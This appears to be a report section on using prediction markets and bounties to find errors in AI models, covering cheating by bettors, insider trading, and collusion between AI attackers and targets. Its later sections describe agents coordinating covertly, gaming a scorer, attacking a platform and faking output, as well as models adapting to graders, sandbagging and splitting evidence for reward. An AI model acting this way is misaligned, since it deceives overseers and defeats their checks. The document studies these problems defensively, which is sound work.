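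The trial provides little evidence on how to settle bets without a known answer, because no human judge took part and the researchers scored every answer against existing labels. It mainly tests whether a model does better after arguing with a copy of itself. Some of the gain might come from answering again, and comparing first and last answers can't separate this from the effect of Adv's arguments. Using the same model in both roles also makes shared mistakes harder to expose, because if M has learned a popular myth, Adv probably has too. The stopping rule is loose, since predictions of 41%, 50% and 59% would count as settled even though the answer changes from no to yes.

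### Later reports

A market can also work without a judge by scoring each trader against someone who forecasts later. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which traders arrive one at a time and each changes the forecast once. After each change, the market closes with a small probability α. It pays the last k traders a flat fee and pays everyone else as if the final forecast were the true probability.

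Suppose a trader moves the forecast for a Portuguese message from 10% to 30% in a market where b = $100. If the final forecast is also 30%, she earns $15.37, the same as her average gain in an ordinary market where the true rate is 30%. If later traders move the forecast back to 10%, she loses $11.63.

The final trader has seen all the earlier reports, so her forecast should contain more information than anyone else's. If the market scored people against the forecast of someone who hadn't seen their reports, they would have a reason to hide unusual knowledge. The customer-service worker in Lisbon might believe the chance of fraud is 30% but report closer to 10%, because a person without her knowledge would probably say that.

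Letting the final trader see the reports creates the opposite temptation. The scoring rewards agreement on a confident forecast more than agreement on an uncertain one, so a trader may exaggerate to make the final forecast more extreme. The k reports made between hers and the final trader's reduce this influence if each adds independent information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough k, every trader does best by being honest if she expects the others to be honest.

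By their formula, k = 6 is enough if each trader has a single yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time. Finer clues require a larger k, because a trader can then exaggerate by a smaller amount. If the two most similar clues differed in strength by only a tenth as much, and nothing else changed, k would have to be 59.

The random ending keeps traders from knowing whether they will get the flat fee. A sponsor who wants an average of 24 scored traders with k = 6 would set α to 1/30. Each trader would then have about an 82% chance of being scored, which gives even those near the end a reason to forecast carefully. A sponsor with six trusted experts could also put them at the end.

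The proof assumes that traders are rational, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs and have clues that are independent once the truth is known. This last assumption fails when many traders have read the same wrong article. If most of them believe a common mistake about tax law, the final forecast will probably repeat it, and someone who knows better will lose money by correcting it. The method also needs many informed people. If only the worker in Lisbon knows about the Portuguese fault, later traders have to decide whether to believe her report without any information of their own to check it against.

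Honesty is a stable outcome, but so is everyone repeating the opening forecast, because nobody gains by being the only one to change it. Scored traders then earn nothing, which is less than they would expect if everyone were honest, so Srinivasan and colleagues consider this outcome less plausible. But their model leaves out the effort of looking for information, and a trader who expects everyone else to copy the forecast has little reason to make that effort. The researchers give no experimental results and call for tests of the method.

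*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that "self-resolving prediction market" is a misnomer, because the method is closer to peer prediction, in which people earn money according to how their answers relate to other people's. It also questions ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, comparing them to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The organisers settled it on final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so the result doesn't show that people forecast well when they know only prices determine their payoffs.

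### Submitted evidence

In the last approach, bettors supply the evidence that settles the bet. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which AI model is better at a particular task. A good set of test questions could settle this, though no future event will. Bettors can forecast the winner, submit test questions with answers, or both. The market closes once it has a set number of questions, K, and each model's score is the share it answers correctly.

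The market draws the winner at random, with each model's chance proportional to e^(score/τ), so the model with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. If one model gets 70% of the questions right, the other gets 60%, and τ = 0.1, the better model has a 73% chance of winning. Raising τ brings the chances closer together.

This randomness reduces what traders can gain by hiding questions that would hurt their bets. With two models, a result by Hossain and colleagues implies that if a trader has m of the K questions, withholding some of them can change either model's chance of winning by at most m/(2τK). They prove that, with a large enough τ, no trader can gain more than a chosen small amount by submitting only part of her evidence.

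The protection can make the result almost random. Suppose one trader has 50 of the 1,000 questions. At τ = 0.1, the limit on her influence is 25 percentage points. Reducing it to one point requires τ = 2.5, and the model that scored 70% then has only a 51% chance of beating the one that scored 60%. Even a model that answered everything correctly would have only a 60% chance of beating one that got everything wrong. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can rank the models by their scores instead, in which case the draw only determines whom to pay.

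Traders can earn money by supplying evidence, without predicting which model will win. The market uses the logarithmic rule, but b falls as the quality of the evidence rises. A trader whose questions lower b from $100 to $99 while the forecast is 50% earns 69 cents whichever model wins, as long as she leaves the forecast unchanged. The same questions are worth less on average when traders are already confident about the result. With two models and b starting at $100, the sponsor can't lose more than $69.31, however many questions people submit.

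One measure of a question's quality is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right, or zero if none get it right. This favours questions that separate the models, but those may not resemble the ones customers ask. Two fraud-detection models might agree on almost all ordinary messages, while the market collects the rare ones on which they differ. Their scores would then show which model is better on those messages but exaggerate the difference a customer would notice.

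The guarantee against withholding assumes that traders start with a fixed set of genuine questions. A trader could instead write thousands, test both models on them, and submit only those that the model she bet on gets right. Hossain and colleagues propose that an AI judge reject questions that are irrelevant or duplicated, or that have wrong answers. Anyone could put up money to challenge a decision, and would lose it if the judge upheld the decision. Other traders can't simply vote on the questions, because many would have bets that depend on the outcome. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the whole market still relies on the AI judge, and they report no experiments.

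An evidence market also needs answers that somebody can check. To compare two fraud models, traders could submit old messages with confirmed outcomes, even though nobody knows in advance which model is better. For a contested tax deduction, they could submit court rulings and expert opinions, but someone would still have to decide which side each one supports.

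## How bettors cheat the sponsor

Bettors can also cheat in schemes other than evidence markets, because they get paid for convincing the sponsor that the model is wrong, which they can do without finding a real error.

### Random claims and extra accounts

In *Beat the Machine*, some players used the crudest method, which was to submit random web pages and dispute whatever the classifier had decided. This pays if the judges make mistakes. Attenberg and colleagues offered up to 50 cents per confirmed error, so if a careless judge accepts 5% of false claims, random pages earn up to 2.5 cents each. A majority vote of three judges who err independently would accept only 0.7% of false claims and cut the earnings to under half a cent, but it would triple the cost of judging. These players are easy to spot because judges reject nearly everything they submit. The researchers recruited players and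 judges through different websites, which made it harder for players to judge their own claims.

A bettor who has found one real error can try to get paid for it several times. If the sponsor pays a flat $100 per certificate of sub-optimality, someone who has found the error in the Portuguese group can split it by day of the week and collect $700. Paying in proportion to the drop in squared error removes the incentive to split, because the seven pieces together reduce squared error by the same 0.002 as the whole.

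Duplicate reports from different people are often innocent. Lee (2026), who works at HackerOne, describes in *Navigating the AI Wave* how several researchers run AI scanners on the same public code and report the same flaws to the company.

Extra accounts also defeat bans. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the curl project tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports, but those people could open a new account the next day. Extra accounts are even more useful when the sponsor gives newcomers something free. Suppose each new account gets a $10 voucher for betting, and winnings are paid in cash. One person opens ten accounts and picks a message with a 10% fraud score. One account buys 100 tickets on fraud at 10 cents each, and the other nine together buy 100 tickets on "not fraud" at 90 cents each. She collects $100 whether or not the message is fraud, without knowing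 anything about it.

A sponsor might notice new accounts taking opposite sides of the same bet, but a careful cheat would spread the bets over many messages. HackerOne now checks people's identities before they can submit to a bounty programme. The checks make extra accounts harder to open, but they may deter someone like the customer-service worker in Lisbon if she doesn't want her employer to know what she has reported. Identity checks matter less in a market scoring rule without vouchers, because splitting a trade among ten accounts doesn't change the total payment.

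### Tuning claims to the holdout set

Suppose the sponsor tells bettors exactly how much each certificate would lower the squared error on its holdout set of 10,000 messages. About 4,500 of these have a correct score of 10%. A bettor divides them into 450 groups of about ten by something irrelevant, such as account number. Each group contains one fraud on average, but by chance some contain none and others contain three. With one or two test submissions per group, she can work out how many frauds each group contains. She then submits one certificate that gives each group its own fraud rate.

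The squared error on the holdout set falls by about 0.004, so at $10,000 per unit she earns about $40, twice what the Portuguese fault pays. On new messages, it rises by about the same amount, because the differences between the groups were due to chance.

The simplest defence is to reveal less. If the sponsor says only whether it accepts a certificate, and requires an improvement of at least 0.0015, all the test submissions fail, because correcting the scores of a group of ten messages would lower the squared error by only 0.0008 even if all ten were fraudulent. The bettor therefore learns nothing from the refusals. The drawback is that an honest bettor whose certificate just misses the threshold learns nothing either.

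Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit on submissions, partly to stop people from repeatedly adjusting a claim and keeping whatever scores better. At ten submissions a day, a bettor would need at least 45 days to test 450 groups, but could do it in less than five by using ten accounts.

A stronger defence is to base the payment on messages that arrive after the submission, since nobody can tune a claim to data that doesn't exist yet. The sponsor then has to pay for new labels, and bettors have to wait for them. Their pay also becomes less certain. On 10,000 new messages, the Portuguese certificate would earn $20 on average, typically varying by about $4 either way.

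Submissions that contain programs create another risk, because the sponsor has to run them. A malicious program could attack the server or perhaps copy the hidden labels. In their 2023 class competition, Globus-Harris and colleagues checked submitted code in an isolated environment with no internet access. The checks also often rejected honest students' submissions for "security" errors because the students had used different software versions.

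### Floods of machine-written claims

In the same competition, one team's automated search submitted so many certificates that other teams' work sat in a long queue. The team hadn't meant to block anyone, but a hostile bettor could do the same on purpose to delay a rival's claim.

Software bounties have had this problem on a much larger scale. The best-known case is curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written from the project's side, confirms that curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 because of junk reports. LWN also blames the volume of AI "slop". Before then, lead developer Daniel Stenberg had added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had.

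Reports kept coming after the payments ended, and by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate in earlier years. But they were much better. Curl confirmed about 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs. The reports may have improved partly because people who only wanted money stopped sending them. Better AI probably helped too, since Lee dates an industry-wide surge in reports to the release of more advanced models in February.

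At one point in October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day (Stenberg's weekly report, 24 October). In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says the reports are typically accurate but too wordy, and that curl can't ignore real vulnerabilities just because AI found them. Many reports describe real but trivial faults. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes AI models trying strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. If a sponsor weighted each fault in a fraud model by its share of real traffic, it would pay almost nothing for faults like these, but it would still have to check the claims.

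Other programmes also stopped paying, for different reasons. Google suspended its open-source bounty until 2027 and said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund, paused new submissions because AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programme had spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws. Penalties for false claims might have helped Google, but they can't help a sponsor that receives more true claims than it can act on. That sponsor has to pay less for finding faults and more for repairing them.

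A penalty deters false claims by making long shots unprofitable. If a confirmed report earns $500 and a rejected one costs $50, submitting makes sense only for someone with more than a 9% chance of being right. Without the penalty, even a 0.1% chance is worth taking if a program writes the report. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a gentler version, in which the bounty platform returns a deposit ($100 in the example given) to anyone who was honestly mistaken. The platform keeps the deposit if a report is spam, clearly machine-written or deliberately exaggerated. This is easier on newcomers than a fee, but somebody has to judge each reporter's effort and intentions. A rule against machine-written text would also penalise accurate machine-written reports like the ones curl now receives.

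Limits on reports can also block valid ones. In June 2026, Apple began capping the number of reports each researcher could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Bynario, a seven-person startup, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. The cap at first kept it from submitting one that Apple later confirmed and fixed. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) announced a minimum reputation score for reporters. Newcomers could still submit a few reports at first, but since February they have had to contact the security team directly.

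HackerOne has kept most programmes open by automating part of the checking. Lee writes that its AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing obvious spam and duplicates. If a reporter comments on a closed report, a person looks at it again, which protects honest reporters, but a spammer's program can write comments too. Google's Android and Chrome programmes ask instead for proof that a computer can check. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as preferring concise reports with only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to validate it. The sponsor can likewise test a certificate of sub-optimality without reading an explanation.

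### Waiting and bluffing

Traders can also cheat one another using only genuine trades. A market scoring rule rewards honesty on each trade taken alone, but *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) points out that this makes honesty the best policy only for traders who ignore how each trade affects their later profits.

Suppose a message is fraudulent exactly when its account is hijacked and its link is fake. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other, so a market with b = $100 opens at 25%. Ana can check the account and Rui can check the link. If Ana trades first and the account is hijacked, she moves the price to 50%. Rui can then infer that the account is hijacked, so he moves the price to 100% if the link is fake and to 0% if it is real. If the account is safe, Ana moves the price to 0%.

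| | Ana trades first | Ana waits for Rui |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's average gain | $21.58 | $34.66 |
| Rui's average gain | $34.66 | $21.58 |

The second trader earns more because the two clues are worth more together than separately. If both traders see this, each waits for the other, and the price may stay at 25% until trading is about to close.

Bettors gain less by waiting when their clues overlap. Suppose the chance of fraud is 50%, and Ana and Rui each have a clue that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. The first to trade then gains $19.27 on average and the second $12.65. Chen and colleagues show that if the clues are independent once the outcome is known, immediate honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently while everyone else is honest. A hijacked account and a fake link are clues that fail this condition, because a legitimate message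 from a hijacked account can't have a fake link.

A trader can also bluff. Suppose she knows that 30% of the Portuguese messages are fraudulent, but first pushes the price down from 10% to 5%. This loses her $17.01 on average. If another trader believes the signal and pushes the price to 2%, she can then move it up to 30% and gain $57.69 on average. Her total is $40.68, compared with $15.37 for an honest trade, and the extra $25.31 comes from the trader who followed her. If someone instead restores the price to 10% before she buys, her two trades together lose $1.64 on average. The sponsor's average bill is the same in every case, but its fraud score is less accurate until the price is corrected, and traders who lose money to bluffs may leave.

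Ostrovsky (2012) proves in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that, for a broad class of tickets, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value implied by all the traders' combined information, even when traders can wait or bluff. Ana and Rui's ticket belongs to this class because it pays in only one of the four possible combinations of clues. The result can fail when no clue is informative alone. For example, if a message were fraudulent exactly when one of the two warning signs was present but not both, Ana and Rui would each still put the chance of fraud at 50% after checking, and neither would trade.

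Ostrovsky's guarantee applies as the market nears its close. That is good enough for a sponsor auditing last month's scores, but not for a company that must decide within seconds whether to deliver a message. That company can shrink the gains and losses on later trades, an approach Ostrovsky credits to Dimitrov and Sami. Ana would no longer want to wait for Rui if trading after him earned less than 62% as much as trading first. But then someone who learns something late has less reason to correct the price. Allowing each person only one trade would prevent bluffing if people couldn't open second accounts.

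### Forecasters who agree on a report

A sponsor can avoid these problems by paying each forecaster separately under a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) notes that the logarithmic rule is less attractive for this because its scores have no lower limit. A sponsor might therefore use the quadratic rule and pay each forecaster $100 minus $100 times the squared error. In one example, one forecaster believes that a message has a 10% chance of being fraud, another believes 50%, and they agree beforehand to both report 30%.

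| Reports | Total pay if fraud | Total pay if not fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 10% and 50% | $19 + $75 = $94 | $99 + $75 = $174 |
| Coordinated: 30% and 30% | $51 + $51 = $102 | $91 + $91 = $182 |

The two forecasters together gain $8 whatever happens if they both report 30% instead of their own, widely different estimates. To share the gain equally, the first pays the second $28 if the message is fraud, and the second pays the first $12 if it isn't. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) describes how larger groups can do the same. The sponsor pays more and also learns less, because the matching reports look like independent agreement. Very similar reports are a warning sign of collusion, but honest forecasters who have read the same evidence also agree.

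To stop two forecasters from coordinating, the sponsor has to change the payment formula. Fees, submission limits and better judges don't help, because both forecasters submit on time and the outcome is genuine. One option is to pay each forecaster her score minus the average of the others' scores. With two forecasters, the payments always add up to zero, so the pair can't gain anything. If a third, honest forecaster joins, the other two can still gain $4 by coordinating, but at the honest forecaster's expense instead of the sponsor's.

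A market scoring rule also prevents a guaranteed gain if the two bettors trade one after the other. Their total pay then depends only on their final forecast, and any change that earns more if the message is fraud earns less if it isn't. But they can use the trick again if an outsider trades between them without reacting to their forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* presents two payment methods designed to keep all forecasters honest even when they can collude or see one another's reports.

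### Changing the outcome or the verdict

A bettor can cheat by causing the event she bets on. She could send a scam message herself, buy 1,000 tickets on it at 10 cents each, and turn $100 into $1,000. The sponsor can make this much harder by choosing messages at random after betting closes, so that hers is unlikely to be among them. Faking a fault in a whole group of messages would take much more effort. To raise the fraud rate in a group of 500 from 10% to 30%, she would have to send about 143 scams. A cap on winnings can make that unprofitable, but it also reduces the reward for finding a large, real fault.

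Forecasts can also change outcomes through the decisions people base on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. For these patients, a forecaster who wants the best accuracy score will say exactly 70%. Any higher forecast would be badly wrong, because it would trigger the care that lowers the risk to 20%. At 70%, the patient doesn't get the extra care, and the forecast is fairly close to the resulting 90% risk.

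Hudson proves that scoring two or more forecasters against one another removes this incentive. If one of them steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, the others' scores rise just as much. In a simple simulated environment, training on this competitive objective reduced manipulation that models had already learned. But the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The bettor who sends her own scam knows something her rivals don't, so competing with them wouldn't stop her.

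Influencing the resolver may be easier than influencing the outcome. If a complaint to the victim's bank settles the bet, a bettor can buy tickets and file a false complaint. If a person settles it, the bettor can exaggerate the problem. LWN notes that reporters labelled every curl report as critical, and Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for anyone to understate a problem. But curl could quickly assess over 90% of its submissions in recent years as less than high severity.

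Bribery becomes a risk when the stakes are large compared with the judge's pay. A bettor who stands to win $1,000 could offer a judge many times the $20 fee for reading one message. Three judges, chosen at random after betting closes and unknown to the bettors, cost three times as much but are harder to bribe, because she would have to find and pay at least two of them. Independent judges still can't tell whether the bettor sent a genuine scam message herself. Delaying payment gives the sponsor time to investigate who sent it.

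### Selling the flaw to someone else

A finder can also take a real error to another buyer. The person who discovers the Portuguese fault could sell it to a gang, wait a month while the gang exploits it, and then claim the sponsor's reward as well. A rise in fraud in that group just before the report would be suspicious, but it could also mean the gang found the fault without help. *High-Quality Chaos* warns that attackers can use the same AI tools to find the same faults. A secret fault is therefore worth less than it used to be, because someone else may report it and the gang may not need to buy it.

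Many defences against other kinds of cheating make it more tempting to sell an error to a gang instead of the sponsor. A gang is unlikely to ask for proof of identity or impose a 30-day wait, and it may pay immediately. A finder who is short of money may prefer $800 from the gang today to $1,000 from the sponsor in three months. An independent resolver makes selling to the gang less tempting if the finder would otherwise doubt that the sponsor will pay.

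| Way of cheating | Deposit or fee | Submission limit | Delayed payment | Independent resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random claims | makes most unprofitable | limits the damage | little effect | rejects most |
| Extra accounts | costs more per account if they submit | needs identity checks | allows time to link accounts | no effect |
| Tuning to the holdout set | makes each try expensive | slows it down | works if new data settles the claim | no effect |
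| Waiting and bluffing | no effect | helps if each person can trade only once | no effect | no effect |
| Coordinated reports | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Changing the outcome | little effect | little effect without a cap on stakes | allows time to investigate | little effect |
| Influencing the resolver | discourages weak claims | little effect | allows time for appeals | helps most |
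| Selling elsewhere | makes it worse | makes it worse | makes it worse | may help |

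## How bettors and the model can come to collude

A person who sells a flaw to a gang is still working against the model's developer, and betting schemes depend on that opposition. They are adversarial only if the target model or its developer loses what the bettor gains, and if neither side can profit from the other outside the scheme. When the fraud model had its own account in a market, every dollar a bettor won came out of that account. In most schemes a sponsor pays instead, so the developer may lose nothing when a bettor wins.

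### Insiders and planted flaws

Suppose an outside auditor pays $50,000 per unit of squared error removed from the fraud model. An engineer at the developer alters the training data so that the model's scores for new accounts writing in Portuguese are too low. A friend submits the correction and collects about $100, which they share. The auditor has paid to repair an error that wouldn't otherwise exist, and the engineer can plant another in the next version. The limit on total payments in a bias bounty doesn't protect the auditor, because it holds only if the model's error never rises again.

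An engineer who only knows about an existing fault does less harm, because the sponsor learns about a real fault from her bet. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". But the engineer also has a reason not to tell her employer about the fault until betting opens.

The insider cases reported at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 involve confidential company information rather than errors in models. In the closest case, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes data from the firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen accounts bet a total of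 $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser, and all had been opened within 40 hours of the announcement. The timing suggests inside knowledge but doesn't prove it. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI has not said which bets the dismissed employee made.

US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over bets on Google's search data. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He has asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Google told CNN that the data came from a tool available to all employees, according to ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google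 engineer for allegedly using insider info*. A sponsor would therefore have to bar a developer's whole staff from betting, not just the team that built the model. It would also have to bar auditors, since a KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026).

A developer can also weaken its own scheme without breaking any rules. If it funds the bets, it pays when a bettor finds a fault, pays again to repair it, and may have to explain it to customers. When bettors find little, the developer spends less and can advertise, for example, that 300 people searched for three months and found only two faults. It can get this result by inviting inexperienced bettors or showing them little of the model.

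Bettors who want to be invited back may go along with this. Suppose a red-teaming firm earns $40,000 per contract plus $100 for each fault it reports. If reporting an embarrassing fault lowers its chance of another contract by one percentage point, the report costs the firm $400 on average and earns it $100.

### Copies that miss the same errors

AI bettors can fail to expose a model even when they have no such incentive. If a copy of the fraud model acts as the bettor, it also gives the Portuguese messages a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Ten-cent tickets look fairly priced to it, so it doesn't buy any. Adding more copies doesn't help, and a sponsor who counts them as independent bettors will become too confident in the model.

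Suppose the sponsor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain fault, and each bettor has a 30% chance of noticing the fault if it exists. Ten independent bettors would all miss it only 2.8% of the time, so if they find nothing, the sponsor can lower its estimate to about 3%. Ten copies of one bettor that always notice or miss the same things would miss it 70% of the time, so if they find nothing, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

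Real copies are probably somewhere in between, because different instructions can lead the same model to different answers. In the market-making trial by Gho and colleagues, models usually became more accurate after arguing with copies of themselves. But the researchers assumed both copies would take part in good faith, and didn't test a trader that argues deceptively.

### Attackers trained beside their target

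A developer can train the target and the bettor together. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that when one AI system helps to train another by determining its reward, training pushes the main system to exploit the helper's weaknesses. A target trained to reduce a bettor's winnings could do so by making fewer errors, or by making errors that the bettor can't detect.

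The incentive to collude is weaker when the bettor only tests a finished model, but some remains because developers may use the test results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings.

The bettor may also learn to save errors for later. Suppose an attacking program can buy 250 tickets a week, and the developer repairs the model for every kind of message the program bets on. The faulty Portuguese group supplies 500 messages a week, half of them with links. If the program bets on messages both with and without links in the first week, it gains about $50 and the developer repairs the whole group. If it bets only on messages with links, it gains the same amount, but the developer repairs only those, so the program can gain about $50 more the next week from the messages without links.

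Training that rewards the program's total winnings over both weeks favours the slower strategy, which leaves half the fault in place for an extra week, even though the program has no agreement with the target. Rewarding each week's winnings separately gives the program no reason to hold back or to reveal everything, since both strategies earn $50 in the first week.

In Hubinger's market making, a trader called Adv argues to move the predictions of a model called M. A short-sighted Adv does have a reason to reveal everything. Suppose Adv has evidence that settles whether the fraud model is faulty. M initially gives a 50% chance that an investigator will conclude the fraud model is faulty, and Adv earns $1 for each percentage point it moves that prediction.

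| | First step | Second step, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence at once | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Evidence in two parts | $25 | $37.50 | $62.50 |

Revealing all the evidence at once moves the prediction to 0% or 100%. If Adv splits the evidence, the first part might move the prediction to 75%. The rest then moves it to 100% three times in four and to 0% otherwise, an average distance of 37.5 points. The average is the same if the first part moves the prediction to 25%. Smaller pieces pay even more. If each piece moved the prediction one point up or down, it would take an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%, and Adv would earn $2,500 for the same evidence.

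Hubinger therefore requires Adv to optimise only its current step, so that it prefers $50 now to $25 now and more later. According to *AI safety via market making*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had rejected an earlier proposal, Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar", because a far-sighted liar would split up information in this way. Hubinger replies that other safety methods also need limits on how far ahead a model optimises. He expects that checking whether a model plans ahead at all will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans, and suggests using M to help.

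A different payment rule can remove the gain from splitting without requiring a short-sighted trader. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = $100, moving the prediction from 50% to the right answer earns a total of $69.31, however many steps the trader takes. But this rule requires the sponsor to know the right answer, which market making was designed to avoid. Short-sightedness also has a drawback, because a trader that cares only about its next payment has no reason to start an investigation that will earn money later.

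Joint training can settle on a poor model even without any holding back. *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, which describes an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, considers a learner that chooses the best model for the cases an adversary selects, when that selection depends on the model. Under certain mathematical conditions, there is always a point where the learner has no reason to change its model. A different model might still have a lower error, because the adversary would respond to it with easier cases. So a sponsor can't assume that a target is as good as possible just because its attacker no longer changes it.

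The sponsor can avoid some of these problems by training a new attacker against a fixed copy of each version of the target. An attacker that won't face the next version gains nothing by holding back errors to exploit later.

### Agents that found one another

AI agents can also coordinate deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave one another messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

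Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the scoring program or information about it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn how the scoring worked.

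The incident shows that running agents separately doesn't guarantee that they act independently, and that they may try to influence the resolver instead of doing the task. It doesn't show that an AI bettor would protect a target it was paid to bet against, because none of these agents had the job of exposing another's errors. It also casts doubt on short-sighted payments as a complete solution, because an agent that sacrifices its own score to help others isn't maximising its next payment. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, which might explain part of this behaviour, but the investigators didn't look into that possibility.

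The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material because there was too much for three people to read. This was a problem because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### Learning to please the grader

A bettor and a target can also come to protect each other because the same resolver shaped both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed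 these preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that didn't include safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so most of the change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty.

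AI bettors trained on their winnings might adapt to a resolver in the same way. Suppose a language model settles the bets and overlooks most errors in Portuguese. A bettor would learn to ignore those errors because betting on them rarely pays, and a target graded by the same resolver would rarely be penalized for making them. The two would seem to be colluding, although each had only adapted to the resolver. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, as their experiments involved no betting and no interaction between a target and an attacker. The tendency to follow the grader also rose more on some tasks than on others.

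### Telling coordination from ignorance

If an AI bettor never buys tickets on the Portuguese messages, the sponsor can change the price to find out why. Suppose the target's estimate is 10%, the true rate is 30%, and the sponsor offers to buy or sell at 15 cents. A bettor that shares the target's estimate should sell, and will lose an average of 15 cents a ticket. A bettor that knows the true rate and is protecting the target has to either stay out, which would look suspicious, or sell at the same loss to keep up the pretence.

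The sponsor can also plant faults in the model. A bettor that misses a fault both alone and alongside other bettors probably can't detect it. A bettor that finds 12 of 20 planted faults alone, but reports only three when it can communicate with copies of itself, is probably holding back. The sponsor could test for favouritism in a similar way, by presenting the target as another company's model.

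These tests are less reliable if the bettor recognises them. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models identified a choice between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user because they expected that answer to score well.

Messages and written reasoning are more direct evidence of coordination, and the OpenAI agents left plenty of both. But a lack of messages doesn't prove ignorance, because records can be incomplete or false. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained output agents had faked, although all the examples they found were small and obvious tests. METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs caused it. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

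### Separate models, hidden resolvers and outside money

Using a different company's model as the bettor should reduce shared blind spots, but may not remove them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. The attack also transferred to two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. A sponsor can measure how much two models' blind spots overlap by planting faults and counting how many both models miss. If each model misses 40% of the faults and their mistakes are unrelated, about 16% of the faults will get past both. If 35% get past both, the second model catches few of the faults that the first one misses.

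A bettor running on a different model might still cooperate with the target. Copies of two OpenAI models worked together in the July incident, though this is weak evidence about whether models from rival companies would.

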